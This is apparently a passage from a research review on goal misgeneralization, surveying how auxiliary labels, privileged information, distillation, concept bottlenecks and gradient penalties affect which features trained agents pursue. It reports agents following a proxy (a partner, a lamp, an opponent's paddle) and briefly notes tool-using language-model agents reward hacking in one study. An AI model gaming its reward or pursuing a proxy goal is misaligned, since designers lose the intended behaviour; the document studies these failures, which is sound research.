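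The listed coordinates and the exact tiles both specify the whole board, but agents trained to predict either one did not show the human pattern of results. Descriptions such as "U shape", and programs with a subroutine for drawing one, instead group different boards by what they have in common. Compared with the ordinary agent, agents that learned to predict human descriptions did better on human-made boards and significantly worse on machine-made ones. Each condition had 15 agents, which makes this result more reliable than the odd-one-out comparisons.

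The numerical summaries could also explain the language results. Kumar and colleagues produced them with RoBERTa, a language model trained on ordinary text, which may represent a phrase such as "U shape" well and a list of coordinates poorly. The coordinate summaries may therefore have lost much of the information in the original sentences. This can't explain the difference between the two kinds of program, because the program summaries came from a separate network that learned to help find the programs.

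This experiment shows that the choice of target affects which regularities an agent uses to achieve its goal. It doesn't separate an intended goal from a proxy, since every agent had to uncover the red tiles on both kinds of board. The result matters for goal misgeneralization when the intended goal depends on a category instead of a single object. For example, a designer who wants an agent to collect anything valuable might have more success with labels that group coins and gems together than with labels for the exact pixels of each.

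### An agent that learned to follow its partner

Accurate labels can also strengthen a feature that the agent should not rely on. In *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023) trained an agent to visit coloured spheres in a 3D world. The correct order changes between episodes, and the agent gains a point for each correct sphere and loses one for each wrong one. With five spheres, a random guess at the order has a 1 in 12 chance of being right. During training, an expert bot that knows the order is present part of the time, so the agent can watch it, follow it and remember its route.

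The agent also had an auxiliary loss for predicting the expert's position relative to its own. The correct position came from a sensor that the policy couldn't use, and a small head predicted it from the memory's output and the current action. The team's earlier preprint, *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), gave this loss ten times the weight of the main one, after finding that agents trained with a higher weight on it made better use of the expert.

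Shah and colleagues later paired the trained agent with an "anti-expert" that always goes to a wrong sphere next. The agent followed it and kept losing points, scoring far below a policy that moves at random. The agent received its past rewards as an input, so it had the information to detect that something was wrong. Bhoopchand and colleagues saw similar behaviour when a bot demonstrated a wrong route and then disappeared. The agent kept following that route on its own.

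The auxiliary loss may have encouraged agents to learn the proxy, because its label was the partner's position and the proxy was following the partner. In the two-feature example, this would be like strengthening the wall instead of the coin. The ablation can't confirm this, because agents trained without the loss didn't learn the task and so had no competent behaviour to compare. They scored zero on average over ten seeds, even with an expert to follow. According to Bhoopchand and colleagues, these agents treated the expert as background noise. The experiment shows that the loss was necessary for learning in that setting, but leaves open how it affected the goal.

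Another of their experiments suggests that the loss doesn't force an agent to depend on its partner. They measured dependence with a score called cultural transmission:

CT = ½ · (A_full − A_solo)/E + ½ · (A_half − A_solo)/E

E is the expert's own score. The A terms are the agent's scores when the expert is present for the whole episode, for none of it, and for only the first half. An agent that can only follow scores about E, 0 and E/2 in these cases, so the metric is ½ + ¼ = 0.75. The metric is about 1 for an agent that also remembers the route perfectly, and about 0 for one that doesn't use the expert.

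In a small, empty world with four spheres, the CT of an agent with the auxiliary loss first reached 0.75 and then approached 1. Later its CT fell back towards 0 while its reward kept rising, because it had learned to try different orders and use the rewards to find the right one without the expert. The agent that Shah and colleagues tested had trained on worlds that became harder as it improved, which kept the expert useful. Agents with the same auxiliary loss could therefore learn either to depend on the expert or to do without it, and the range of training tasks seems to have influenced which they learned.

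Bhoopchand and colleagues attribute the failure to the training partners, which were nearly always right. Following the partner therefore earned almost the same reward as visiting the spheres in the correct order, as in other cases of confounded training. They suggest training with partners of varying quality, including some with different goals. Keeping the auxiliary loss during such training would also test its role in the failure. If the agent learned to follow good partners and ignore bad ones, that would show that representing a partner's position does not by itself make the agent follow it.

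A second test would train another agent with a head that predicts the position of the next correct sphere instead of the partner's position. The environment tracks that sphere throughout training, so it can supply this label. Pairing each agent with the anti-expert would show if the label affects whether the agent pursues the partner or the correct sphere, provided that the agent with the new label learns the task.

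## Using privileged information and seeing what the trained agent keeps of it

The identity of the next correct sphere is privileged information, which means it is available only in training. Training an extra head to predict it is one way to use it. A designer could also give it to the agent as an input that is later removed, to a teacher that the agent copies, or to the critic that helps train the action head.

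| Route | What it acts on | What the designer discards after training |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction target | The shared representation | The label head |
| Input, later removed | The representation, though it may make the feature less necessary there | The input and the layers that read it |
| Better-informed teacher | The actions, and the representation through them | The teacher |
| Better-informed critic | The speed of learning, plus the representation if the critic shares layers with the policy | The critic |

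In the two-feature example, a temporary input has no lasting effect if the encoder is fixed. The encoder represents the coin's direction with strength 1 and the wall's with strength 3. Suppose the action head also receives the coin's true direction as an input of strength 4. Contributions to the output are proportional to the squared strengths, so the extra input supplies 16/26 of the output, the wall 9/26 and the encoder's own coin feature 1/26. Once the designer removes the input and retrains the head, the coin's share returns to 10%. An encoder that is still learning could end up worse, because the extra input removes much of the error that would have strengthened its coin feature.

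A critic that sees more has a different limit. The average update to the policy is

E[∇ log π(a|o) · (R − V(s))]

where o is what the agent observes, a its action, R the return and V(s) the critic's estimate from the full state s. In any given state the critic's term averages to

V(s) · Σₐ π(a|o) ∇ log π(a|o) = V(s) · ∇ Σₐ π(a|o) = 0

because the probabilities always sum to 1. A separate critic that knows the coin's coordinates therefore makes the updates less noisy without changing their average. It can affect the goal if it shares layers with the policy, or if the algorithm uses its estimates in place of later rewards and those estimates are wrong.

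A teacher acts on behaviour most directly, but under confounded training its moves say no more about the goal than the reward does.

### The original idea and generalized distillation

Vapnik and Vashist introduced learning with privileged information in 2009. One of their examples, which Sharoni and Sabato (2023) recount in *On the Capacity Limits of Privileged ERM*, is predicting the outcome of surgery from what doctors know beforehand. For past patients, the hospital also has records from during and after the operation.

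Their method extends the support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that separates two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, by a margin. An ordinary SVM solves

minimize ½‖w‖² + C Σ ξᵢ, subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0

The slack ξᵢ is the amount by which example i may fall short of the margin, so hard examples have large slacks. Sharmanska, Quadrianto and Lampert (2014), in *Learning to Transfer Privileged Information*, explain why the slacks matter. If an oracle supplied them, the classifier would approach the best one at a rate of 1/N instead of 1/√N in the number of examples N, and 100 examples could do the work of 10,000. Vapnik and Vashist's SVM+ approximates the oracle by computing each slack from the privileged information x*:

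ξᵢ = w*·x*ᵢ + b*

It learns w, b, w* and b* together, with an extra penalty on the size of w*, and the finished classifier uses only w and b. In the surgery example, the later records might show that a patient did badly because of an unforeseeable accident, so the classifier doesn't have to predict that case correctly.

Privileged information here changes how much each example counts, but reweighting examples cannot separate a goal from a perfect proxy. An SVM's weights are always a weighted sum of its training inputs. In the two-feature example, all those inputs are multiples of (1, 3), so no choice of slacks can raise the coin's share of the weights.

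Generalized distillation, which Lopez-Paz and colleagues proposed in 2016, passes on the teacher's predictions instead. Provodin, Katsimerou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Knowledge Transfer in Learning Using Privileged Information*, set out its two stages. A teacher g_t first learns to predict the label y from the ordinary input x and the privileged information z. Its softened predictions are

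sᵢ = softmax(g_t(xᵢ, zᵢ) / T)

where a higher temperature T makes the probabilities more even. A student g_s, which sees only x, then minimizes

(1/n) Σ [(1 − λ) ℓ(yᵢ, softmax(g_s(xᵢ))) + λ ℓ(sᵢ, softmax(g_s(xᵢ)))]

The loss ℓ measures the error of a prediction, and λ sets how much the student copies the teacher's outputs rather than the true labels. The student's representation changes only as much as needed to match these targets.

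### Doubts about what the student learns

Provodin and colleagues reran the experiments behind generalized distillation and found other explanations for the gains, namely small training sets and short training. In a simulation with 50 input features, the privileged information was each example's exact distance from the boundary between the classes. With 200 training examples, distillation raised accuracy from 87% to 95%. With 1,000 examples, a student trained without distillation reached 94%, and with 2,000 it matched the distilled student. On handwritten digits, the teacher saw full images and the student saw them shrunk to 7 by 7 pixels. The distilled student's advantage was visible after 50 passes through the data, where the original experiment had stopped, but disappeared with longer training.

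They also examined TRAM, a method that uses privileged information only during training. One head receives this information and trains the shared encoder, and a second head then learns to predict from the encoder's features alone. In a synthetic test, replacing the privileged information with zeros gave the same performance, so the benefit came from the architecture.

On four real datasets, neither method beat an ordinary network, although in every case a teacher that kept the privileged information did better:

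| Dataset | No privileged information | Generalized distillation | TRAM | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat buyers | 63.13 | 62.88 | 62.89 | 73.23 |
| Heart disease | 61.64 | 61.11 | 61.62 | 67.38 |
| Hazardous asteroids | 90.28 | 90.29 | 90.26 | 91.35 |
| Smoking and drinking | 69.05 | 69.09 | 66.54 | 73.08 |

The first two rows give a ranking score, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, and the last two give accuracy. Most of these datasets are large, so there may still be a benefit when labels are scarce.

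The theory is no more encouraging. According to Provodin and colleagues, existing proofs either assume that the student gains from the teacher's information or derive it under conditions that are hard to check. They also work through a linear case in which the privileged features are independent of the ordinary ones. With n examples, dₓ ordinary features, d_z privileged ones, label noise σ² and privileged effects v, the expected squared error in the student's weights is

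- without privileged information: dₓ(σ² + ‖v‖²) / (n − dₓ − 1)
- with distillation, leaving out a negligible term: dₓ‖v‖² / (n − dₓ − 1) + dₓσ² / (n − dₓ − d_z − 1)

For n = 200, dₓ = 50, d_z = 10 and σ² = ‖v‖² = 1, the error rises from 0.67 to 0.70 because the teacher estimates more weights from the same data, and the extra noise passes to the student.

Sharoni and Sabato found a limit on a more general version of the SVM+ idea, called privileged empirical risk minimization. The learner chooses a classifier h and a function φ that uses the privileged information to mark examples to ignore:

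minimize over h and φ: Σ max{1[h(xᵢ) ≠ yᵢ], 1[φ(x*ᵢ) = 1]}

Each example adds 1 to the loss if h gets it wrong or φ ignores it. The risk of overfitting depends on how flexible the pair is. VC dimension measures this flexibility as the largest number of examples that a class of functions can label in every possible way. An earlier proof put the pair's VC dimension at d + d*, the sum of the two classes' dimensions. Sharoni and Sabato give a counterexample in which each class has dimension d and the pair has dimension 3d, and prove an upper bound of about 13.8(d + d* + 1). They conclude that no worst-case guarantee can improve on ordinary training unless the privileged class is at most about as complex as the ordinary one. Using high-resolution images as privileged information for a low-resolution classifier would usually fail this condition.

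This matters for rare training levels where the coin is away from the wall. If φ receives the coin's distance from the wall, it can mark exactly those levels to be ignored, and h can keep following the wall without extra penalty.

A 2026 analysis gives a more general account of when privileged information could help. Bokov, Schmitt and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Value of Privileged Information Using a PAC-Bayesian Approach*, separate its potential, the advantage of a predictor that keeps the information, from its realization, the part that survives removal. They start from a prior, a distribution over candidate predictors fixed before training, and compute

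Z = E_prior[exp(−λ · training error)]

which is large when many candidates fit the data. (Here λ sets how strongly training favours a good fit.) The measure of potential is

ΔZ = log Z_always − log Z_never

for predictors that always or never have the privileged information. They prove that ΔZ is positive exactly when the always-informed predictor has the lower upper bound on its error. A lower bound of this kind doesn't guarantee a lower error, so they add a stricter condition that does, with high probability. For realization, let D be the rise in average training error when the designer removes the information from the learned predictors. If ΔZ > λD, the resulting predictor has a better upper bound than one that never had the information.

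The theory requires bounded losses and a removal procedure fixed before training. The losses in the experiments were unbounded, so ΔZ served only as an indicator. One experiment fitted two overlapping clusters to eight points, using each point's cluster as the privileged information. ΔZ correlated at 0.91 with the improvement on test data. In both experiments, the removal procedure left the learned parameters unchanged, which avoids the difficult part of the problem.

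Bokov and colleagues therefore don't refute Provodin and colleagues, whose four teachers showed a potential benefit that wasn't realized. Neither analysis is about goals, because both measure average error on data like the training data. When training is confounded, the intended goal and the proxy do equally well on such data.

### Input or output when the data shift

*In-N-Out* (Xie, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) makes the comparison most relevant to a change of situation. It compares giving the network auxiliary information as an extra input with training the network to predict that information before it learns the main task. The three shifted tests were classifying gender in photographs of celebrities in hats, finding cropland in satellite images of two US states outside the training region, and identifying types of land cover in Africa.

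| Task and test data | No auxiliary information | As input | As output | Both (In-N-Out) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrities, familiar | 90.5% | 92.4% | 94.0% | 93.4% |
| Celebrities, shifted | 72.6% | 77.4% | 77.7% | 79.4% |
| Cropland, familiar | 94.5% | 95.3% | 95.1% | 95.5% |
| Cropland, shifted | 90.3% | 84.2% | 91.6% | 91.9% |
| Land cover, familiar | 75.9% | 76.6% | 72.5% | 77.4% |
| Land cover, shifted | 58.3% | 54.8% | 61.0% | 61.5% |

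On both satellite tasks, giving the model extra information as input helped in familiar places and hurt in new ones, while training it to predict that information helped in new places. In-N-Out combines the two by using the model that takes the extra input to label more images from familiar places, then training the model that predicts it on those images. Unlike privileged information, the extra input was still available at test time, so the harm came from relying on it rather than from losing it.

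The choice of information also mattered. For cropland, the information was location coordinates and vegetation measurements. Using only the vegetation measurements as input raised accuracy in the new states from 6 points below the baseline to 1.5 points above it.

Unlike the baseline, the output models also trained on images from the shifted regions, without labels for the main task, so the comparison between them mixes two changes. In a smaller land-cover experiment, accuracy in Africa was 59.8% when this first stage of training used both familiar and shifted images, and 57.7% when it used only familiar ones, which was no better than ordinary training. The error intervals overlap, but the result fits the argument for labelling some pictures with the coin away from the wall.

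Xie and colleagues also prove that predicting auxiliary information never increases the expected error under a shift, in a linear model with

w = Bx, z = Aw + Cu, y = θ₁·w + θ₂·u + noise

The input x determines a few hidden features w. The auxiliary information z and the target y depend on w and on u, which x doesn't reveal. Learning to predict z recovers w, and a model that predicts y from w can err in fewer ways than one that uses all of x. If z is an input instead, the model can also infer u, which improves its predictions on familiar data but may magnify its errors when u changes.

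The proof assumes unlimited unlabelled data, enough labelled examples, and auxiliary information rich enough to recover all of w. It allows the shift to change x and u but not the equations, and it requires the input's covariance matrix to be invertible, meaning that no input feature is an exact linear function of the others. In the two-feature example the coin's direction always equals the wall's, so the matrix isn't invertible and the theorem doesn't apply. The theorem covers training in which the data already determine the right answer, even if only weakly.

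### How a better-informed teacher can create a proxy

Privileged information can also introduce a proxy. Suppose an agent starts in the middle of a corridor with a coin at one end, too far away to see. The agent can see a lamp from the start, and in 90% of training levels the lamp is at the same end as the coin. The teacher is given the coin's location and walks straight to it.

The teacher's first move is towards the lamp 90% of the time, so a student that can see only the lamp imitates the teacher best by moving towards the lamp with probability 0.9. After that, the student's previous move predicts the teacher's next one perfectly, because the teacher never turns round. A student that learns from recordings can therefore use the lamp to choose an end and keep walking towards it. An agent trained by reward could instead learn to check the lamp's end first and go back if the coin isn't there.

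| Levels with the lamp at the coin's end | Teacher finds the coin | Student finds the coin | Agent that checks both ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100% | 82% | 100% |
| 50% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| 0% | 100% | 10% | 100% |

The 82% is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1. If the lamp were at the same end as the coin in every training level, the student would copy the teacher without error and collect full reward, so its training performance would not show that it was following the lamp.

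Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, prove the general rule behind the 0.9. If f(s) is the part of state s that the student sees, the best imitation is

π_student(o) = E[π_teacher(s) | f(s) = o]

The student averages the teacher's choices over all states that look the same to it. The resulting difference between student and teacher is called the imitation gap.

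Often the gap produces incompetence rather than a wrong goal. In one of their games, the first of four doors gives a reward of 1 but needs a code, which the agent can learn by trial and error. Of the other three doors, one gives 2 and two give −2, and the good door changes in each episode. A teacher that knows the good door opens it at once. Its student can't tell which door is good, so the best it can do at imitation is pick among the three at random, for an average reward of −2/3, and it never practises the code. When something the student can see, such as the lamp, correlates with what the teacher knows, the same imitation gives the student something to pursue competently.

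The gap can be large even when the teacher sees only slightly more. In a gridworld where the agent searches the corners for a goal, Weihs and colleagues varied how far the student and teacher could see and trained 25 students for each combination. Students did nearly as well as possible when the teacher saw exactly as far as they did, and much worse when it saw a little further.

Their remedy, ADVISOR, adds a second action head that only imitates. Where this head fails to match the teacher, the method relies less on imitation and more on reward:

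L = w(s) · L_imitation + (1 − w(s)) · L_reward, with w(s) = exp(−α · distance between teacher and imitating head)

On the doors game, ADVISOR earned the full reward of 1, whereas pure imitation averaged −0.59 and combinations of imitation and reinforcement learning averaged −0.17 at best. In a realistic simulator, it reached a given location 88.2% of the time, compared with 79.0% for reinforcement learning alone. Reinforcement learning did slightly better at finding a given kind of object, succeeding 31.6% of the time against ADVISOR's 29.9%. But ADVISOR detects only the gaps that cause imitation errors. If the lamp were always right, the imitating head would match the teacher everywhere, w(s) would stay near 1, and the student would keep learning to follow the lamp.

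A student can learn a proxy even when it can see what matters. In an example from *CIVIL* (2025), a person teaches a robot to pick up a cup that always stands next to a bowl, and the robot may learn to locate the cup by looking at the bowl. The previous move in the corridor is also a well-known correlate, and *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) treats reliance on previous moves as a widespread problem. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019), driving agents that received a record of the car's past positions predicted held-out demonstrations better than agents without the record but drove much worse. Accurate imitation is therefore poor evidence that the student has learned what the teacher responds to.

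### Language models as their own teachers

Recent work on language models often uses one model as both teacher and student, as Li and colleagues did with hints. On-policy self-distillation usually compares the model's predictions instead of its activations. The model writes an answer, and training moves its predictions on that answer towards those it makes when its prompt also includes privileged information, such as a worked solution. According to *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026), the method is popular because it gives feedback on every token, needs no second model, and trains the student on situations it actually reaches.

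Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, applied the idea to agents that use tools. Their privileged information came from successful runs of a stronger model, as a list of tool calls, the tools' names alone, or a short hint. Their main method, π-Distill, trains the model with and without this information at the same time:

J = α · J_teacher + (1 − α) · J_student

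Both terms reward success on runs that the informed teacher generates and penalize differences between the teacher's and student's predictions. The penalty is meant to stop the teacher from acting in ways the student can't follow. It addresses the imitation gap by constraining the teacher, whereas ADVISOR changes what the student copies.

With Qwen3-8B, π-Distill succeeded on 41–44% of held-out travel-planning tasks and 30–31% of customer-service tasks, depending on α. Reinforcement learning alone reached 27.5% and 23.9%. Training on the stronger model's full reasoning, followed by reinforcement learning, reached 32.3% and 29.1%. Penaloza and colleagues also tested the agents on airline bookings and seven search tasks. These tests show whether skills carry over, but they don't include cases where pursuing the intended goal and pursuing a proxy would lead to different behavior.

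The researchers removed a tool for transferring customers to a human because it consistently led to reward hacking, and they changed the travel-planning reward because agents settled on unwanted behaviour. Both problems came from the original reward, so they aren't examples of goal misgeneralization, and the researchers made both changes before comparing the methods. Tokens that referred to the privileged information, such as "hint", also showed unusually large differences between teacher and student. A student that copied them would mention a hint it had never received. The researchers added a penalty on these tokens, but it made little difference to final performance.

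In *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Shrestha and Tessier (2026) asked whether students learn from the content of the privileged text at all. The students answered without extended reasoning ("thinking mode"). The researchers varied whether the teacher used it and which solution the teacher saw. Each column of the table gives average scores for Qwen3-8B on a different set of benchmarks.

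| Teacher | Solution in its prompt | Trained on maths | Trained on science |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | None | 35.6 | 52.8 |
| Not thinking | Correct | 59.5 | 53.3 |
| Not thinking | From another problem | 67.6 | 53.7 |
| Thinking | Correct | 59.4 | 60.7 |
| Thinking | None | 60.3 | 60.8 |

Giving the teacher a solution to the wrong problem worked at least as well as giving it the correct solution, and a thinking teacher did about as well with no solution. The correct solution did help some smaller models on maths. Shrestha and Tessier trained each condition only once. The two kinds of teacher also differed in other settings, such as the maximum length of the student's answers, so comparisons within one kind are safer.

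They then tried to measure what the student had taken from the solution. Let T be the teacher's predictions with the solution, N its predictions without it, and S the student's. The teacher's total correction splits into two parts:

log T − log S = (log T − log N) + (log N − log S)

The first part comes from the solution, and the second would be there without it. With a thinking teacher, the student's predictions moved more in the direction of the second part. But directions computed from an unrelated problem matched the student's changes about as well. For Qwen3-8B with this teacher, the two directions from the right problem together accounted for 94% of the change after maths training and 97% after science training. The two directions from a different problem accounted for 96% and 98%. A student that moves towards its teacher may therefore have learned nothing specific from the privileged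 text.

Other 2026 papers reached similar conclusions. *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* (2026) also substituted unrelated problems and solutions, and concluded that the gains come mainly from how the added text changes the teacher's behaviour. *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge* (2026) describes such teachers as "thinking switches" in its full title. However, in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) found that the method lowered accuracy by up to 17% in relative terms for models that already reason at length.

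Penaloza and colleagues measured task success, and Shrestha and Tessier measured accuracy and changes in predictions, but neither study measured goals. The multiple-choice problems of Mishra and colleagues, in which the correct answer was always option A during training, would allow a direct test. A self-teacher that sees the worked solution would still favour A as the final choice, but its corrections would also cover the reasoning before that choice. After training, the researchers would shuffle the options and compare the student of this teacher with one whose teacher saw an unrelated solution and one whose teacher saw none. If only the correct solution weakened the preference for A, the solution's content would have changed what the model pursues. The test should score the chosen option, not the reasoning, because the two sometimes disagreed in the original study.

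## Limiting what the decision can rely on

An auxiliary loss lets the action head use anything in the representation. Other methods limit this. A concept bottleneck gives the action head only a short list of human-named quantities. A penalty on reliance keeps the input unchanged but raises the loss when the output depends on something the designer considers irrelevant.

### Passing the decision through named concepts

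Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, write such a network as f(g(x)). The function g turns the input x into concepts, which should match human labels c, and f computes the output from those concepts alone. A CoinRun agent of this kind would look roughly like this:

```
game screen → g → coin's position, nearest enemy, next gap → f → next move
```

There are three ways to train the two parts. L_C is the error in the concepts, and L_Y is the error in the output y.

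| Training | What g minimizes | What f minimizes |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | L_C(g(x), c) | L_Y(f(c), y), using the true concepts |
| Sequential | L_C(g(x), c) | L_Y(f(g(x)), y), with g already fixed |
| Joint | L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ·L_C(g(x), c) | The same sum |

For an agent, L_Y becomes the reinforcement learning loss. The joint version then has the usual loss, L_reward + λ·L_aux. The only difference is in the architecture, where the action head gets all its information about the screen through the concepts.

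In the two-feature example, a bottleneck that passes on only the coin's direction raises the coin's share of the output from 10% to 100%. This assumes that g has correctly identified the coin. Suppose instead that g learned from pictures in which the coin was always at the end wall, and encodes the two features with the same strengths of 1 and 3. Its "coin direction" is then 0.1s + 0.9p, so f still mostly follows the wall, because the confounding is now in g instead of the action head.

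Koh and colleagues tested a bottleneck under a change of background, using 112 attributes such as wing colour as the concepts. The researchers cut birds of 200 species out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. During training, each species appeared against its own kind of background, such as a forest path. For the test, they shuffled the backgrounds among the species.

| Model | Error on ordinary photographs | Error with shuffled backgrounds |
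|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 17.5% | 62.7% |
| Joint bottleneck | 19.9% | 48.2% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 24.3% | 49.6% |
| Independent bottleneck | 24.0% | 48.2% |

The bottlenecks did somewhat worse on ordinary photographs and 13 to 15 points better after the shuffle, though they still misidentified nearly half the birds. Some of these errors came from g, which got about eight of the 112 attributes wrong per bird after the shuffle, compared with three to four on ordinary photographs.

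Koh and colleagues attribute the benefit to several species sharing each attribute, so that red wings, for example, appear against many backgrounds. But *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) points out that the processed dataset gives every image of a species identical attributes, by majority vote. Because the background determined the species in the training images, it also determined all 112 labels. A network could have predicted "red wings" from the background alone, but only by memorizing which places went with red-winged species, and looking at the wing is simpler. So a label may help even when the proxy predicts it perfectly, if the rule connecting them is complicated enough. CoinRun probably lacks this advantage, because "just in front of the end wall" is a very simple rule for locating the coin.

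It is also unclear how much the bottleneck itself contributed, because training on the attribute labels might have produced some of the improvement without it. Koh and colleagues trained another network that predicted the attributes as an auxiliary task, with no bottleneck. It had the lowest error of all on ordinary photographs, at 16.2%, but they don't report its error on shuffled backgrounds.

### Pong agents that followed the opponent's paddle

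*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) describes bottlenecked agents built for nine Atari games. An extractor lists the objects on the screen with their positions, sizes and colours. Fixed formulas then compute relations between them, such as the distance between two objects. A small network learns from reward to choose moves using these numbers, and the researchers then convert it into a decision tree that a person can read.

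In Pong, these agents scored 17.2 on average, compared with 16.4 for ordinary deep agents and 14.6 for a human player. But the decision tree showed that the agent was comparing its own paddle's height with the opponent's and largely ignoring the ball. The researchers found that the opponent's paddle follows the ball with a small delay. Over 100,000 frames, the correlation between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle was 99.6%. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the opponent's paddle the more reliable signal.

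When Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible but left it in play, both kinds of agent fell to the level of random play. Importance maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output, had not revealed this problem. For the deep agents, they highlighted both paddles and the ball, as one would hope. Such a map can show that the opponent's paddle affects the agent's output without showing what the agent uses it for.

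The remedy was to delete the opponent from the list of objects. Agents trained on the shortened list scored 17.5 in the ordinary game and could also play when the opponent was invisible. They could win without seeing the opponent by hitting vertical shots that it has difficulty returning.

The bottleneck alone didn't prevent the problem, since agents with the full list of objects learned the same shortcut as ordinary ones. Readable concepts made the proxy easier to identify, but a person still had to read the tree, find the behaviour suspicious and work out how the opponent moved. Delfosse and colleagues also found that agents stopped relying on the opponent when they earned extra reward for keeping their paddle level with the ball. To use that fix, someone has to know the intended feature but not the proxy.

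Their extractor was also nearly perfect, because it read the objects' positions from the game's memory. The researchers also tested a version that missed 5% of objects and added random position errors of about three pixels. Network-based agents, without the final decision tree, learned about as well as before in every game except Kangaroo. But random errors are fairly harmless. An extractor trained on confounded pictures would make systematic errors, such as reporting a coin wherever it detects the end wall, and deleting "end wall" from the list would not fix them.

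The Pong result is limited as evidence about goals because hiding the opponent removes the signal the agent steers by, so the agent becomes incompetent instead of competently pursuing something else. Delfosse and colleagues also built a version in which the opponent stays visible but stops moving after it returns the ball. This version comes closer to separating the two goals, because following the opponent and reaching the ball then require different moves.

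A designer who deletes a concept should then retrain the model, because the remaining weights were fitted to work alongside the deleted ones. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) compares deleting concepts with and without retraining on the task of telling waterbirds from landbirds. Retraining one model with only bird-related concepts raised accuracy on the two hardest combinations of bird and background by about 10 and 6 points. Deleting the background concepts without retraining raised accuracy by 40 points for landbirds on water, but lowered it by 23 points for waterbirds on land and by 53 points for waterbirds on water.

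### When concepts carry more than their names suggest

A bottleneck restricts the action head to the concepts only if the concept values carry no other information. Suppose g outputs s + 0.1p as the coin's direction. The value is 1.1 or 0.9 when the coin is to the right, and −0.9 or −1.1 when it is to the left. The sign gives the coin's direction, but the magnitude shows whether the wall is on the same side, so an action head with several layers could recover the wall's direction exactly.

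Researchers call this leakage. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures it by comparing "soft" concepts ĉ, which are probabilities, with "hard" ones c, which are yes-or-no values:

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

H(y | c) is the uncertainty about the target y that remains once the hard concepts are known. The formula gives how much further that uncertainty falls when the soft values are also known, so it is zero if they add no information about y.

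Joint training encourages leakage, because L_Y falls whenever g passes on useful information, even if that information has nothing to do with the concept's label. Koh and colleagues found a probable case in a model that grades arthritis from knee X-rays. With a moderate weight on the concept loss, replacing two predicted concepts with their true values reduced the grading error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. With a weight a hundred times smaller, replacing predictions with true values slightly increased the error, because the concept layer no longer represented the concepts it was labeled with.

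According to *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021), soft concepts leak even when g is trained separately and the concepts are irrelevant to the task, and adding more random concepts increases the leakage. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) attributes the leakage to the concept layer projecting each image onto a smaller space, which preserves some of the structure of the original data.

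Rounding every concept to yes or no closes this channel, but there may be others. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) also counts side channels, through which information reaches the output without passing through the concepts. Designers may add one because a short list of concepts is rarely enough. A CoinRun agent needs to know about platforms and gaps as well as the coin, and a designer who can't list everything may connect the screen directly to the action head. The action head can then also use the wall's position, and the concepts are again just an auxiliary task.

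One test for leakage is to retrain the model with concept labels shuffled between images, so that the labels contain no information about the image or the target. If the model still predicts the target well, its concept layer must be carrying information other than the labelled concepts. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) used this test and a second one, which compares the model's accuracy when it uses its own concepts with its accuracy when the concepts are revealed to it. An earlier design whose output layer reads continuous concept values leaked strongly, while the paper's own design showed no sign of leakage.

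A model may predict a concept accurately from the wrong part of the image. In the bird models, *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) found that the "wing" concept depended on the whole bird and "leg color" did not depend on the leg. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) reports that a chest X-ray model used the same image regions for every concept when all the images in a class had identical labels. A network trained on such labels can recognize the class and infer its attributes without looking at each one. Both findings depend on saliency maps (also called importance maps), and the 2021 paper suggests that existing maps may be poorly suited to this purpose.

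### Penalizing reliance on the proxy

If the designer knows what the decision should ignore, a penalty can discourage its use without a complete list of concepts. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, have a person mark irrelevant parts of the input. For example n and input feature d, such as one pixel, the mask A_nd is 1 if the feature should be irrelevant and 0 otherwise. The network then minimizes

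L = −Σₙ Σₖ y_nk log ŷ_nk + λ₁ Σₙ Σ_d (A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σₖ log ŷ_nk)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

The first and last terms are the usual classification loss and a penalty on large weights θ. The middle term uses the input gradient, which measures how much the predicted log probabilities would change if feature d changed slightly. For an agent, the probabilities of its moves would replace the class probabilities.

In the two-feature example, the gradient with respect to the wall's direction is w₂a₂, so the penalty is λ₁(w₂a₂)². Of the splits that earn full reward, only w₁a₁ = 1 and w₂a₂ = 0 avoids the penalty. The penalty therefore determines the goal in this example even if no training level separates the coin from the wall, and an ordinary label head can't guarantee this.

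Ross and colleagues tested this with 5-by-5 images that two rules classified equally well. In one class, the four corners had the same colour and the middle three pixels of the top row all had different colours. In the other class, neither was true. Networks consistently learned the corner rule, but learned the other rule when they were penalised for relying on the corners. This took about 1,000 images with the corners marked, or 5% of the dataset, but 50 were enough if every training batch included marked images. With a penalty of intermediate strength, the networks used a mixture of the two rules.

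In another experiment, each image of a handwritten digit had a small grey square in one corner. The square's shade depended on the digit in training but was random at test. An ordinary network got 99.6% of the training images right but only 55% of the test images. Without the squares, it got 96% of the test images right. Penalizing the network for relying on the squares solved the problem.

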